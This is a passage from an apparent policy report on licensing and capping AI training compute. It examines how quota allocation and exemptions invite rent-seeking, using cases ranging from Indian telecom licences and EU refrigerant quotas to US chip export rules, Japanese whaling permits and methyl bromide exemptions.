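The most practical licensing regime would probably limit chips, which inspectors can count, and use FLOP to decide which runs need permission. Capability tests would then identify models that the FLOP threshold had wrongly exempted or wrongly covered. Spending is useful mainly as a cross-check, since a very large cloud bill would be a reason to investigate a company that reported only a small training run.

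According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), a new Californian bill backed by Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker would limit the share of compute that the largest laboratories may devote to AI that improves itself. The bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. An obvious weakness is that a laboratory that doubles its chips can double its work on self-improvement without breaking the cap. The cap is also harder to check than any limit in the table, because inspectors would have to establish what each computation was for, and the same experiment might improve a product or help design its successor.

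## Allocating licences without inviting bribes

Once a regulator has chosen a unit and a limit, it has to decide which companies may use the permitted compute. If companies want more than the limit allows, quota is worth money, and applicants will spend money to get it. The allocation rule largely determines whether they spend it on bids, idle chips, shell companies or bribes.

### Why a binding quota creates rent

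A quota binds when companies would use more than it allows. Suppose that running an advanced chip costs $20,000 a year and that companies would run a million chips at this price, but the government allows only 600,000. Users then bid up the price of chip time to, say, $35,000 per chip per year. Permission to run one chip is now worth $15,000 a year, and the rent on the whole quota is $9 billion.

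Anne Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), argued that competition for such rents can waste resources worth as much as the rents themselves. Her model has two occupations, farming and importing. Under free trade, importers earn no more than farmers. An import quota raises the price of imports, so importers with licences earn more, and people leave farming to try for a licence. They stop when the average income from importing and licence-seeking has fallen to the farm wage:

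farm wage = (import margin × units imported) ÷ (importers + unsuccessful licence seekers)

The quota fixes the amount of imports, so the extra people seeking licences don't increase imports, and the economy loses the food they would have grown. Krueger derived from this equation that the total rent equals the farm wage times the number of unsuccessful seekers. If the rent is $10 million and the wage is $50,000, the equivalent of 200 people work full time trying to get licences.

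Krueger argued that bribes lead to waste as well as moving money from applicants to officials, because people also compete for the government posts that bring in bribes. They do so by spending years on qualifications or by waiting unemployed for an appointment.

Krueger put rents in India in 1964 at 7.3% of national income, with import licences the largest source. She put rents from import licences alone in Turkey in 1968 at about 15% of gross national product. Both figures are rough. The Indian one relies on an official committee's statement that import licences were worth 100% to 500% of their face value, though Krueger cautiously used 75%. The Turkish one comes from a sample covering about a tenth of imports. Both also measure what the licences were worth, and the waste from competing for them was that large only if people competed fully.

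A compute licence would probably attract fewer competitors. Suppose a regulator will grant one licence for a very large training run, which will add $1 billion to the winner's profits, and five equally placed companies apply. With a one-in-five chance, each could justify spending up to $200 million, and together they could use up the whole billion. In a standard model by the economist Gordon Tullock, each company's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent on influence. Each of n equal applicants then spends:

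prize × (n − 1) ÷ n²

Five applicants would spend $160 million each, or $800 million in total. Two applicants would spend $500 million between them. A regulator can therefore reduce the waste by restricting who may apply, but Krueger pointed out that it then openly favours one group.

*Rent Seeking*, a later survey, qualifies her argument. It notes that economists can seldom measure the losses directly, and concludes that they are smaller in rich democracies, where people usually lobby in groups for benefits that the whole group shares. This conclusion is less reassuring for compute, because a licence for one training run benefits one company.

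The rent also depends on the type of licence. If any company can get one by meeting a safety standard, a licence is worth much less than if the government issues only three a year. Krueger thought that a complete ban on an import might do less economic damage than a quota, since nobody would compete for licences. Scher and colleagues' proposed ban above 10^24 FLOP has this advantage, though companies would still have reason to lobby for its repeal.

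### Discretion: Indonesian beef and lobsters

Krueger wrote that when officials decide case by case, applicants travel to the capital, hire officials' relatives, offer officials jobs after retirement, or pay bribes. Two well-documented examples of bribery come from Indonesia.

In the early 2010s Indonesia restricted beef imports to encourage domestic production, and beef prices rose. An importer, Indoguna Utama, wanted an extra 8,000 tonnes of quota. It promised about 40 billion rupiah (then about $4 million) for the help of Luthfi Hasan Ishaaq, president of the agriculture minister's party. That was 5,000 rupiah, or about 50 US cents, per kilogram of beef. Investigators made arrests in January 2013, after the company had handed over 1.3 billion rupiah. A court sentenced Luthfi to 16 years in prison, which the Supreme Court raised to 18.

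Edhy Prabowo, Indonesia's fisheries minister, lifted a ban on exporting lobster larvae in 2020, and his ministry then chose which companies could export them. In 2021 a court found that he had taken about 25.7 billion rupiah and $77,000 from exporters. He received five years in prison, which an appeal court raised to nine and the Supreme Court cut back to five.

Both cases were discovered because Indonesia had an independent anti-corruption commission that could tap telephones. In a country without such a commission, the same permits might have left no record of corruption.

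### First come, first served: Indian telecom licences

Allocating licences in order of application can still invite bribes if officials control the dates. In January 2008 India's telecoms ministry used this method to issue 122 mobile-phone licences at a price set in 2001. On 10 January officials announced that they would consider only applications received by 25 September 2007, although the deadline they had originally published was a week later. They then gave the remaining applicants a few hours to collect their letters and meet the payment conditions. Some companies already had their bank drafts ready, and those that met the conditions first moved ahead in the queue.

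The licences were worth far more than the ministry charged. Swan Telecom paid less than $400 million for its licences, and the Emirati company Etisalat soon agreed to pay about $900 million for some 45% of Swan. In February 2012 the Supreme Court cancelled all 122 licences, calling the procedure arbitrary.

In December 2017, however, a trial court acquitted the former minister, A. Raja, and his co-defendants because prosecutors had not proved their case. The prosecutors appealed, and in 2024 the Delhi High Court agreed to hear the appeal. Bribery remains unproven. Even without bribery, the method is flawed, because a queue for something sold well below its value rewards anyone who learns the dates early.

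### Applications filed to block rivals: the Birla group

A company may also want a licence so that a competitor can't get it. Until 1991 most large Indian companies needed government permission to build or expand a factory, and planners set a target capacity for each industry. The economist R. K. Hazari, in reports to India's Planning Commission in 1966 and 1967, found that the Birla group, one of the country's largest business houses, had filed many applications for the same products and left many of the resulting licences unused. An unused licence still counted towards the target, so officials had a reason to refuse the next applicant. A government inquiry in 1969 found similar behaviour among other large groups. *Rent Seeking in India* attributes such behaviour to entrepreneurs pursuing opportunities in government offices when these pay better than opportunities in the market.

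To discourage companies from holding licences they don't use, the regulator could take a deposit for each licence and refund most of it if the company returns the licence early. This would be better than cancelling licences that go unused for a set time, because the threat of cancellation might lead a company to start a large training run just to keep its quota.

### Shell companies: European refrigerant quotas

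Since 2015 the European Union has limited sales of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Producers and importers receive annual quotas, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The quotas were free at first, with 89% going to established companies according to their past sales and 11% reserved for newcomers.

The reserve was supposed to keep the market open. As the total quota shrank and HFC prices rose several-fold in 2017 and 2018, more than a thousand newcomers applied, many with no history in the gas trade. Some owners registered several companies to collect several shares. Krueger had described the same effect in import licensing, where too many small importers enter the business if officials divide a fixed amount among everyone who applies.

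The EU responded in 2019 by treating companies with the same beneficial owner (the person who ultimately controls them) as one applicant. Its *Regulation (EU) 2024/573* (2024) kept that rule and required newcomers to have three years' experience in trading chemicals or servicing equipment. It also ended free allocation. According to WiseTech Academy's *EU strengthens controls of fluorinated gases in international trade operations*, companies now pay €3 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent and may buy less than their full allowance. Until the end of 2027, any allowance they decline goes free to companies that paid for their full allowance.

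The fee makes a shell company more expensive, but it removes only part of the rent if the quota is worth more than €3 a tonne. The ownership rule is easier to apply to compute than to gas imports, because a regulator would need to investigate who controls perhaps a few dozen applicants instead of a thousand, and so would need fewer staff.

### Inflated baselines: OPEC's oil reserves

A formula removes discretion but gives applicants a reason to change the numbers that go into it. Krueger's example was India, which allocated imported materials in proportion to factory capacity. Companies expanded factories that were already partly idle, because a bigger factory brought more import licences.

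The same thing could happen with chips. Suppose the government divides the $9 billion quota from the earlier example in proportion to the chips each company owns, and the industry owns a million in total. A company that buys another 10,000 gains about 1% of the quota, worth $90 million a year, or $9,000 a year per new chip, even if it never uses them.

Countries could raise their reported oil reserves without building anything. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) introduced production quotas for its members in the 1980s, and members discussed using reserves as one criterion for allocating them. Reported reserves rose from about 67 to 93 billion barrels in Kuwait in 1984, from 33 to 97 billion in the United Arab Emirates in 1986, and from 170 to 255 billion in Saudi Arabia in 1988. None of these countries had announced discoveries on that scale.

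Sceptics conclude that OPEC members inflated their reserves to claim larger quotas. Others reply that governments were correcting cautious estimates left by the foreign oil companies whose fields they had taken over. The fields have since produced oil for some forty years, which suggests that the old figures were too low. But OPEC never adopted a published formula based on reserves, and the governments did not let outsiders audit the fields, so no one can say how much of the reported increase was real.

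A compute regulator can avoid most of this dispute by using a baseline date from before anyone proposed the quota and taking the numbers from chip manufacturers' sales records. Past training compute would make a worse baseline, because often only the company knows how much it used.

### Bribery and the purpose of a licence

Misallocated import licences mainly cost money, but a safety licence obtained by bribery may also put people in danger. Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006), in *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, tested this by randomly assigning 822 applicants for driving licences in Delhi to three groups. They offered one group a cash bonus for getting a licence quickly, gave another free driving lessons, and left a comparison group to apply as usual. After applicants got their licences, the researchers gave them an independent surprise driving test.

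The bonus group got licences 40% faster than the comparison group and at a 20% higher rate, according to the World Bank's *Does corruption produce unsafe drivers?*. The 2007 version, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, adds that members of this group were more likely to make illegal payments and to get a licence without knowing how to drive. They paid agents, who had contacts in the licensing office and could get a client out of the official test. Roughly seven in ten successful applicants never took that test, and about six in ten failed the researchers' version of it. When the researchers sent people to ask agents for prices, the quotes hardly depended on whether the client could drive.

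Bertrand and colleagues also found that examiners failed many applicants regardless of skill. They concluded that officials made the procedure harder to collect bribes. Free lessons did raise an applicant's chance of getting a licence, but paying an agent was more reliable.

An AI company racing its competitors is much like the bonus group, since it gains from a fast decision whether or not its model is safe. A vague safety standard would let a corrupt examiner delay any application, as the Delhi test did. The Delhi applicants were watched less closely, though, because they were unknown to the public, while journalists and competitors would follow every application for a frontier licence. The researchers' surprise test is still worth copying. A second team of evaluators that issues no licences could retest a sample of licensed developers and publish how often it disagreed with the licensing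 team.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration wrote quotas for AI chips into US law in its last days, in January 2025, through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) describes the rule as possibly "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history".

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes a three-tier system for exporting advanced chips. The United States and 18 allies kept almost unrestricted access. Officials would normally refuse export licences for China, Russia and about twenty other countries. Every other country, including Israel, Singapore and several EU members, received a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027.

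Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An 8-bit operation therefore counts half as much as a 16-bit one, and a manufacturer gains nothing by making a chip fast only at low precision. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the quota equalled about 50,000 H100s.

Every country in the middle group had the same quota, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* remarks, so India could import no more than Malta. Equal quotas are hard to game because there is no baseline for a country to inflate, but they ignore need. Within each country's quota, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve applications until the quota ran out and refuse them afterwards, which was in effect first come, first served.

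Large data-centre companies could buy chips outside the host country's quota if they were authorised as "validated end users", which meant meeting long lists of security requirements and passing a review by several agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company called ABC, whose chips count against the host country's quota until it is authorised and receives its own allocation.

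These allocations let a company from a middle-group country buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times the quota for its whole country, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Companies from the United States and its 18 allies could get a single authorisation covering many countries, but had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power within the allied group and could place no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States.

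A government could also double its country's quota by signing an agreement with Washington, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. Each buyer could import a further 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and outside the quota. Thirty buyers using that allowance in full would import 807 million TPP in one year, more than their country's three-year quota. As with the European reserve for newcomers, an owner with several companies would have had an advantage unless officials checked who controlled them.

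Most of the rent therefore lay in the authorisations, where officials had the most discretion. Whether companies would have fought over them is unknown, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement.

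### The terms for selling H200s to China

The Trump administration returned to case-by-case decisions. On 8 December 2025 the President announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that the government carried this out partly through a tariff on the chips when they enter the United States for laboratory testing on their way to China.

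The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) contains the other terms, in force since 15 January 2026. They cover chips below 21,000 TPP and below 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The exporter must certify that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert manufacturing capacity from American users;
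- the chips are not for military use, and the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment;
- the total TPP of that chip exported to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the total shipped to customers in the United States since its launch.

The last condition limits an exporter's shipments to China to half its shipments to American customers, so every further American sale raises the limit. If Nvidia has shipped two million H200s to American customers, for example, it may send up to a million to China. The exporter also supplies the American figure, so it could raise its allowance by overstating domestic sales, just as an OPEC member might have raised its quota by overstating reserves. BIS therefore needs to check these certifications, and has said it will do so routinely.

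The first results became public on 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records that the law normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved total is more than 17 times the number of chips the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical middle-group country, and the rule had given China no quota.

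EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists approvals for exactly 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 AMD chips each for DiDi, Kuaishou, a ByteDance subsidiary and a Tencent subsidiary. BIS may have been applying an unpublished limit per buyer, although the January terms contain none. If so, either the limit applied separately to each manufacturer, or ByteDance and Tencent doubled their share by applying through subsidiaries. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) gives a different figure of up to 100,000 chips per company. Applicants cannot plan around an unpublished limit, and outsiders cannot check whether officials applied it evenly.

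Case-by-case approval also left room for pressure from above. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. This reported pressure illustrates how much the outcome can depend on one person's priorities, though it is not evidence of bribery. The committee objected that the approved buyers included companies the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military, such as Alibaba and Tencent. However, Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some of them to the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

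Approvals are a poor measure of deliveries. The records list the sales as approved but not shipped, and Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China issues its own import licences, also case by case, and the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came only in August. The low volumes are therefore weak evidence of whether the American limit works.

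Like the EU's refrigerant fee, the 25% payment moves part of the rent from the companies to the public. It also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. A compute regulator should not keep the fees it collects, and the officials who set the cap should not be responsible for raising revenue.

### Choosing a method for a few rich applicants

Each method has a characteristic weakness, and the small number of frontier developers makes some of them worse and others easier to manage.

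| Method | How applicants game it | Precaution for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | Influence or bribe officials | Published criteria and reasons; a second team that retests |
| First come, first served | Learn the dates early | None that is worth the trouble |
| Formula | Inflate the baseline | A baseline date in the past; manufacturers' sales records |
| Lottery | Enter through many companies | One entry per beneficial owner; no resale |
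| Auction | Collude, or buy quota to keep it from rivals | Sealed bids, a minimum price and a limit on each owner's share |

Lotteries have the worst record of attracting speculators. In the 1980s the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used them to award mobile-phone licences and received nearly 400,000 applications, many from people who did not intend to run a telephone network. One group won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. A compute regulator with a dozen known applicants could prevent such speculation, but a lottery would still leave to chance which laboratory trains the next frontier model. A lottery is probably most useful for deciding the order in which examiners review applications.

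Officials can hardly avoid judging safety case by case, because no formula can establish whether a developer can control its model. But the officials who judge safety do not need to decide how much compute each company gets. A regime could require every applicant to pass a safety review, with no limit on the number that pass, and then divide the quota among those that pass by auction or formula. A bribed examiner could still admit an unsafe company, but could not increase its share of the quota.

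Auctions have an advantage in the second step. Companies that would otherwise spend money on influence pay it to the treasury instead, where it is not wasted. With few bidders, though, collusion is easy. In a German spectrum auction in 1999 with ten blocks for sale, Mannesmann bid 18.18 million marks per megahertz on half of them and 20 million on the other half. New bids had to be at least 10% higher, and 18.18 million plus 10% is about 20 million. T-Mobile understood the signal and bid 20 million on the cheaper half, and the auction ended with the two companies sharing the spectrum equally. Sealed bids would have prevented this signal. A minimum price limits the damage if bidders collude, but it can be too high, as in India's telecom spectrum auction of November 2012, which followed the court's cancellations and raised only about a third of its target.

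### Whether auctions entrench the largest firms

Many people object that an auction would give the quota to the richest company. The leading company might even pay more than the compute is worth to it, because every unit it buys is one that a competitor cannot use. This is a serious problem, but the usual alternative, a formula based on past use, also favours the leading company and gives it the licences for free.

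The regulator can limit how much any one owner may buy, but this can reduce auction revenue. Suppose the quota is 100 units and four companies each want up to 60. They value a unit at $50 million, $40 million, $30 million and $20 million, each bids its true value, and all winners pay the highest losing bid. Without a limit, the highest bidder gets 60 units and the second gets 40, at $40 million a unit, so the treasury collects $4 billion. With a limit of 30 units per owner, the top three bidders get 30 each and the fourth gets 10. The price falls to $20 million a unit and revenue to $2 billion.

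Under the limit, four companies can train models instead of two. But the winners' combined profit on the quota rises from $600 million to $1.8 billion, so they keep part of the rent that the auction was meant to capture. They also have more reason to lobby over the limit, because the leader would gain from raising it and the smallest company would gain from keeping it low. The legislature should therefore set the limit in the statute, where officials cannot adjust it for one applicant.

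Discounts for small bidders are another common remedy, but the FCC's experience with them was discouraging. In an auction that ended in January 2015, two little-known companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, won spectrum with small-business discounts worth $3.3 billion. The satellite-television company Dish Network owned 85% of each. The FCC refused the discounts because it found that Dish effectively controlled both companies. A compute regulator that favours small laboratories would have to examine more than shareholdings, because a large cloud company can control a start-up by supplying its chips, even if it owns no shares in the start-up.

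## Limiting exemptions

A cap that most companies can tolerate will hurt a few badly, and it may stop work that nearly everyone wants done. Legislators usually grant exemptions to avoid this, and often could not pass the law without them. Quotas commonly exempt researchers, the armed forces, users who would suffer unusual hardship, and users too small to be worth regulating.

These exemptions all tend to grow. A tighter cap makes quota more expensive, so more applicants can truthfully claim hardship. Research has no agreed definition, so a company can describe ordinary production as an experiment. Security users can refuse to show outsiders what they are doing. An exemption for small users gives large companies a reason to work through small ones.

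In the earlier example, a country allows 600,000 chips when companies would like to run a million. If exempt users run another 30,000 outside the quota in the first year and double that number every year, they will be running 480,000 by the fifth. The country will then have 1.08 million chips running, although nobody has broken the law or raised the cap.

### Hardship: small American refineries

The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires refiners and importers to ensure that a minimum volume of renewable fuel, mostly corn ethanol, is blended into petrol and diesel. Although it sets a minimum rather than a maximum, exemptions weaken it in the same way they weaken a quota. A refinery that processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year to exempt it because of "disproportionate economic hardship". The figures below come from *Renewable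 Fuel Standard* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Year the exemption covered | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8 | 7 |
| 2014 | 8 | 5 |
| 2015 | 7 | 6 |
| 2016 | 19 | 1 |
| 2017 | 35 | 1 |
| 2018 | 31 | 6 |

The number of small refineries had been falling for years, so the jump in exemptions did not come from new entrants. A new administration took office in 2017, and a federal court ruled that year that the EPA had been reading "hardship" too narrowly. A written procedure for deciding applications might have slowed the change, but the agency had none. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, the exemptions for 2018 removed 1.43 billion gallons of renewable fuel from the requirement, or 7.4% of that year's total.

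Outsiders could not easily check who had benefited. Neeley (2018), in *EPA Waivers Top 1 Billion Gallons*, reported that the EPA declined to give details of the companies receiving waivers. The size test also applied only to the refinery, not to the company that owned it. Reuters reported in 2018 that the EPA had exempted three small refineries belonging to Andeavor, one of the country's largest refining companies.

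In 2022 the EPA instead refused every application for 2019 to 2021 and reversed the 31 exemptions for 2018. The reversal changed little in practice, because the EPA did not make the 31 refineries supply the missing fuel. It justified both decisions by arguing that small refineries recover the cost of complying in the price of their fuel. GAO found that the EPA had never checked its assumption that all refineries pay the same price for the tradable credits they use to comply, and that small refineries had on average paid more. A federal appeals court threw out most of the refusals in 2024. In August 2025 the EPA decided 175 applications at once, granting 63 full exemptions and 77 half exemptions.

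Most exemptions also came after the EPA had set each refiner's obligation, so no other company made up the shortfall. The obligation is a percentage:

required percentage = renewable fuel required ÷ (all petrol and diesel − exempt petrol and diesel)

If the law requires 20 billion gallons of renewable fuel in a market of 200 billion, each refiner must supply 10%. Exempting 14 billion gallons of petrol and diesel afterwards reduces the supply of renewable fuel by 1.4 billion gallons. If the EPA subtracts the 14 billion first, the percentage rises to 10.75% and the other refiners supply the full 20 billion. The EPA announced in December 2019 that it would account for expected exemptions this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2020).

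Under the new method, the other refiners bear the cost of a generous exemption, so they have a reason to object to it. A compute regulator could get companies to watch one another's exemptions in the same way by setting aside 30,000 of the 600,000 chips for exempt users and allocating only the other 570,000.

### Favouritism: exclusions from the China tariffs

In 2018 the Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods and let American importers apply to exclude particular products. The Office of the US Trade Representative ruled on the applications. Its stated criteria included whether the tariff would severely harm American interests and whether a substitute was available from outside China.

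*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined 7,015 applications for tariff exemptions, of which officials approved 1,022, or 14.6%. It compared the results with each company's political donations in the 2016 election cycle. The donations came about two years before the tariffs, so companies could hardly have made them to win an exemption.

A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans, who controlled the executive branch, raised the chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.4 points. In the five days around the announcement of an approval, the company's shares rose by about 0.55% more than expected, or about $51 million for the median company.

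Favouritism explains only some of the approvals. Applications that met the stated criteria also did better, and Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political spending officials would have approved about 930 applications, roughly a tenth fewer. That is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many companies lost an exclusion because they had backed the other party. Donors may also differ from other companies in ways the study missed, although the results held when the researchers left out particular states and industries. The findings cover a single administration, as the researchers note in their summary for the Cato Institute.

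The same study found no link between donations and approval in the exemptions from the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. The Commerce Department ran that process, and an inspector general oversaw it. Oversight may explain the difference, but the two processes also covered different products and applicants. Even with oversight, the inspector general warned in 2019 of an appearance of improper influence in the steel process. Auditors quoted by Public Citizen found that the Trade Representative's office had not fully documented how it made decisions in the China process, which left less to inspect.

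### Research: Japan's whaling permits

The 1946 whaling convention lets any member government permit its own nationals to kill as many whales as it thinks fit "for purposes of scientific research". These whales do not count against the International Whaling Commission's limits. The Commission's scientists can comment on a research plan, but the government makes the final decision, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling*.

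The exemption mattered little until the Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Japan objected at first, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. According to the summary of the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Japan set its yearly sample at 300 minke whales for the first seven seasons and later raised it to 400. In 2005 it began a second programme, with yearly targets of 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. Japan killed more than 10,000 minke whales under the two programmes while the commercial limit was zero.

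Australia took Japan to court in 2010. The judges declined to define scientific research or to rule on the merit of Japan's questions. They asked whether the design and scale of the programme were reasonable for achieving its own stated aims, and compared the plan with what Japan had done:

- Japan had doubled the minke sample without showing why its new aims required it.
- It had killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks, yet it never revised its aims or its targets.
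- The minke catch fell from 853 in the first season to 103 in 2012–13, while Japan maintained that the research was still producing meaningful results.
- About 3,600 dead minke whales had led to two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which concerned the programme's aims.

The court held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them. The court's test is useful because a judge can apply it without being an expert in the field. But the ruling came 27 years after the first research hunt. Japan returned to the Antarctic in 2015 with a new plan for 333 minke whales a year, and in 2019 it left the Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

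The convention also allowed Japan to sell the meat. The court accepted that sales could help pay for research, but not that a government could kill extra whales to raise the money. It found evidence that funding had influenced the programme's design.

### An exemption that shrank: methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. Because it damages the ozone layer, a treaty called the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for "critical uses" with no practical substitute.

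Growers applied to their government for exemptions, and the government put forward the uses it considered critical. Under the Montreal Protocol's *Decision XVI/2*, an expert committee reviewed these requests and the treaty's members decided on them. In the United States, the EPA then issued a rule releasing the approved amount. The whole process could take up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

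At first the system seemed to be failing. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that American agribusiness sought exemptions while some treaty members resisted them, and that chemical companies did not foresee substitutes for every use. For 2005, the first year of the methyl bromide ban, the United States received exemptions equal to 37% of its 1991 consumption, according to *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. The phase-out schedule had already cut production and imports to 30% of the 1991 level by 2003, and stocks made up the difference.

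After that the amounts fell in most years and never rose. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) gives the totals for industrialised countries:

| Year | Requested (tonnes) | Approved (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 |
| 2015 | 412 | 412 |
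| 2024 | 18 | 3.9 |

The only request for 2025 was for 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide, to treat a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, Canada. Atmospheric measurements support the reported decline. The concentration of methyl bromide fell from about 9 parts per trillion in the late 1990s to under 7 by the mid-2010s, although much of the gas comes from natural sources.

### Why the methyl bromide exemption shrank

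Other countries decided whether to grant each methyl bromide exemption, and they had no need to please strawberry growers in the country that was asking. They approved a tonnage for each country and use, which lapsed at the end of the year. The Montreal Protocol list for 2016 includes 3.24 tonnes for American cured pork. Committee members also had to disclose their interests, and the treaty's members had agreed that requests should not rise except in unforeseen circumstances. Publishing the decisions cannot alone explain why these exemptions were limited, because the tariff exclusions and whaling permits were public too. Putting a number on each permit is not enough either, since Japan chose the numbers on its own whaling permits.

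Refusals account for only a small part of the fall. From 2005 to 2013 the members approved between 80% and 96% of what governments requested each year. The requests themselves fell by 98% between 2005 and 2015, mainly because growers found other fumigants, better plastic films and ways of growing plants without soil. The exemption also contributed, because it required applicants to show that they were looking for alternatives, and growers who expected less gas each year had good reason to look. This could reduce requests only if there were alternatives to find.

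Stocks also make the decline look neater than it was. American companies held almost 10,000 tonnes in 2005, more than the American exemption for that year. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel warns that some users may have drawn on old stocks instead of changing their methods.

The same treaty also exempts fumigation to stop pests from crossing borders, known as quarantine and pre-shipment use, from the phase-out, with no tonnage limit. This use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. The boundary between the two exemptions has been open to interpretation. Canada requested a critical-use exemption for its strawberry nursery, while American nurseries have fumigated similar plants under the quarantine rules. The lack of a limit may not be the only reason quarantine use held steady, because quarantine users also had fewer substitutes.

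AI developers want more compute every year, and demand will probably keep rising. Strawberry growers could get a clean field without methyl bromide, so the methyl bromide system faced pressure for exemptions only in its first few years. Limits on compute exemptions would have to withstand that pressure for longer.

### Exemptions proposed for compute

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed exemptions for compute. Its technical body could authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe. Some exempted runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the general ban. The United States and China could each veto an exemption, but the draft does not limit the number or size of exemptions.

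**Military and intelligence use.** Scher and colleagues would not exempt armed forces from the training limits. They would let sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access, though they acknowledge other members may see this as unfair. A full exemption would be easy to abuse. A defence ministry could hire a commercial laboratory to train a model at a secret site, and the laboratory could later use the model or its methods in a product. To limit such abuse, the military's share should come out of the national quota, and the government should publish the total even if the purposes stay secret. Any model that moves to civilian use should count against the company's own quota. Foreign governments would still have to trust the published total or insist on some access.

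A company could exploit an exemption for academic or safety research by presenting a product as an experiment, since almost any training run produces knowledge. Even honest safety work can have commercial value. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers and became a standard part of making chatbots. A company could also claim a medical exemption for a general model, because a model trained on medical papers and everything else is also good at medicine.

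The whaling judgment suggests a workable test, in which a reviewer compares the compute requested with the stated research question, and later with the compute used and the results published. Selling a model trained under a research exemption is the equivalent of selling the whale meat, so the regulator should forbid it unless the developer first obtains ordinary quota for the model. This would leave most university research alone and remove much of the profit from relabelling commercial training as research.

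**Small developers.** The same draft exempts training runs below 10^22 FLOP and owners of up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A large company could fund many small ones and have each train a part of its model. The draft forbids owners to network small groups of chips into larger ones or to move them between sites to avoid monitoring. A regulator should also look at who owns and funds a developer, which the refinery rule failed to do. If the aim is only to spare start-ups paperwork, waiving fees and simplifying forms is safer than exempting them from the limit.

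**Inference.** Most proposals exempt inference so that people can keep using existing models, and this could easily become the largest exemption. A developer could use inference to generate training data, or the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs, and describe this as running a finished model. It could also use its models to design their successors. Scher and colleagues judged that models in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. A year later, Amodei cited AI's growing role in its own development as a reason to slow down.

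A narrower exemption would cover only inference for outside customers. Work that a developer's models do for the developer would count against the quota, as would any output the developer keeps for training. Inspectors would still need a way to tell these workloads apart.

### A consortium above the cap

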